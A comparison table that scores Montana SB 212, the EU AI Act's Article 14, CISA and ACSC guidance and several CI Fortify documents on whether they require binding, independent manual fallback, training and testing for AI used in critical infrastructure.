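| Text | Binding? | Independence | Manual operation | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 as introduced | Never became law | Operation without the AI, but no separate network or sensors | Yes, return to human control | No | Yes, of the policy that contains the fallback |
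| Montana SB 212 as enacted | Yes | No | No, only a risk management policy | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Yes, for infrastructure from December 2027 | No | No, only override and stop | In oversight only | Of the AI system only |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC, December 2025 | No | No, but suggests checks with other sensors | Manual or traditional automation | In checking the AI and keeping up operating skills | Of the AI system only |
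| CISA fact sheet, May 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes, as practice with no set interval | Yes, routine |
| CI Fortify, Australia, 2025 | No | From other networks only, for three months | For tasks that cross the network boundary | No | Of backups, isolation and rebuilding |
| CI Fortify, United States, May 2026 | No | From other networks only, for weeks to months | Yes, if isolation fails | Yes, as rehearsal | Yes, through rehearsal |
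| CI Fortify joint guide, July 2026 | No | From other networks only, for "an extended period" | Expected, but with no detail | No | Of isolation only |
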